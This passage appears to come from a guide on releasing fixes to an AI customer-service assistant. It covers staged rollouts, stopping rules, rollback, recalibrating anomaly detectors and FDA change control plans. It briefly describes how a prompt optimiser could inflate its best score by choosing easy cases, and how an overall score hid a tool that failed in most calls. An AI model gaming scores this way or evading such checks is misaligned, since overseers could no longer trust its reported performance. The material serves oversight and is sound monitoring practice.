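The shop still needs a small first group, because in a shadow run the customers respond only to the old version. If 5% of customers get the new prompt, the group has about 100 new-line conversations a day, and failures among them should fall from 20 to eight. Staff would probably notice this improvement within a day or two, but the five or so conversations that the new prompt breaks would be hard to spot among a dozen ordinary failures on older products. The shop can then increase the share in steps, for example to 25% and 100%. It should release one repair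 at a time, since overlapping changes made the causes of Claude Code's decline hard to separate.

Engineers should decide before a release which results will stop it. Tian and colleagues rejected a change if the average score fell by more than 0.02, the share of successful runs fell by five percentage points, or the rate of missing answers or repeated tool calls rose by five points. They had first measured how much scores varied by chance, and treated a difference below 0.035 between two averages of four runs as noise. *SPEAR* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser that automatically restores an earlier prompt when the score on the full test set falls below its previous best. Scores on selected samples do not count as a new best, so the optimiser cannot raise its best score by choosing easy cases.

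A stopping rule needs more than one overall score. In one experiment by Lbath and colleagues, a proposed change raised the success rate by 15 points even though its new tool failed in 590 of 611 calls. A separate check caught the failures, and the repaired tool later produced the experiment's largest gain. Across two experiments, their tests rejected the proposals in 17 of 22 rounds.

The refund shop could stop the release if a test martingale on the first group's failures reaches its limit. It should also stop the release immediately if the assistant reveals even one customer's address to someone else. To allow a rollback, engineers need to keep the old model, prompt, rules and detector thresholds together. A rollback cannot recover refunds the assistant has already paid, so the shop also needs a list of the conversations the new version handled.

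### New baselines for the detectors

A repair can make existing detectors inaccurate. Retraining changes a model's activations and token probabilities, so a Mahalanobis detector that still uses the old averages may flag too many conversations or too few. If 5% of acceptable conversations exceeded the old threshold instead of 1%, staff would get about 2,500 false alarms a day instead of 500. A new prompt can have a similar effect because it is part of the text the model processes. A detector that applies a separate, unchanged model to customers' messages alone avoids this problem.

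Thresholds for doubtful answers can also become wrong, since the repaired model may be more or less confident than the old one. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that a warning signal may not work as well after an update as it did before. Engineers should run the new version on a fresh set of conversations, have staff confirm which outcomes are acceptable, and recompute the thresholds. The LLM judge should stay the same throughout the release.

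A rule changes which conversations reach the assistant. Because 1,200 conversations now go to staff, the assistant's failure rate no longer measures failures across the whole service.

The alarm for the overall failure rate would also keep going off until the shop retrains the model. The shop's limit is 0.75%, and the rate would be 0.99% after the prompt change, 0.80% with the rule, and 0.70% after retraining. Staff could miss a new problem because the alarm would already be going off for one they know about. The shop could monitor the older products separately, with their own limit, and restart the test for the new line after each repair.

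### Approving repairs in advance

Makers of medical devices may need a regulator's permission to change their software, which can delay a repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before anyone makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device include three things:

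- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new devices of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

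For example, a company that sells software for detecting tumours in scans might expect hospitals to install new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners and set a minimum accuracy for both the old and new scanners. It could also limit how many tumours the retrained software misses that the previous version detected, and explain how the company would return to that version.

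Some changes still require a new application, and the FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties.

A plan can speed up only the repairs that the manufacturer foresaw. If a device fails for an unexpected reason, the manufacturer may have to restrict its use while seeking approval for a repair. Similarly, the refund shop's managers could approve updates to the table of return windows in advance, provided the regression tests pass, but require a separate decision before the assistant can make a new kind of payment.
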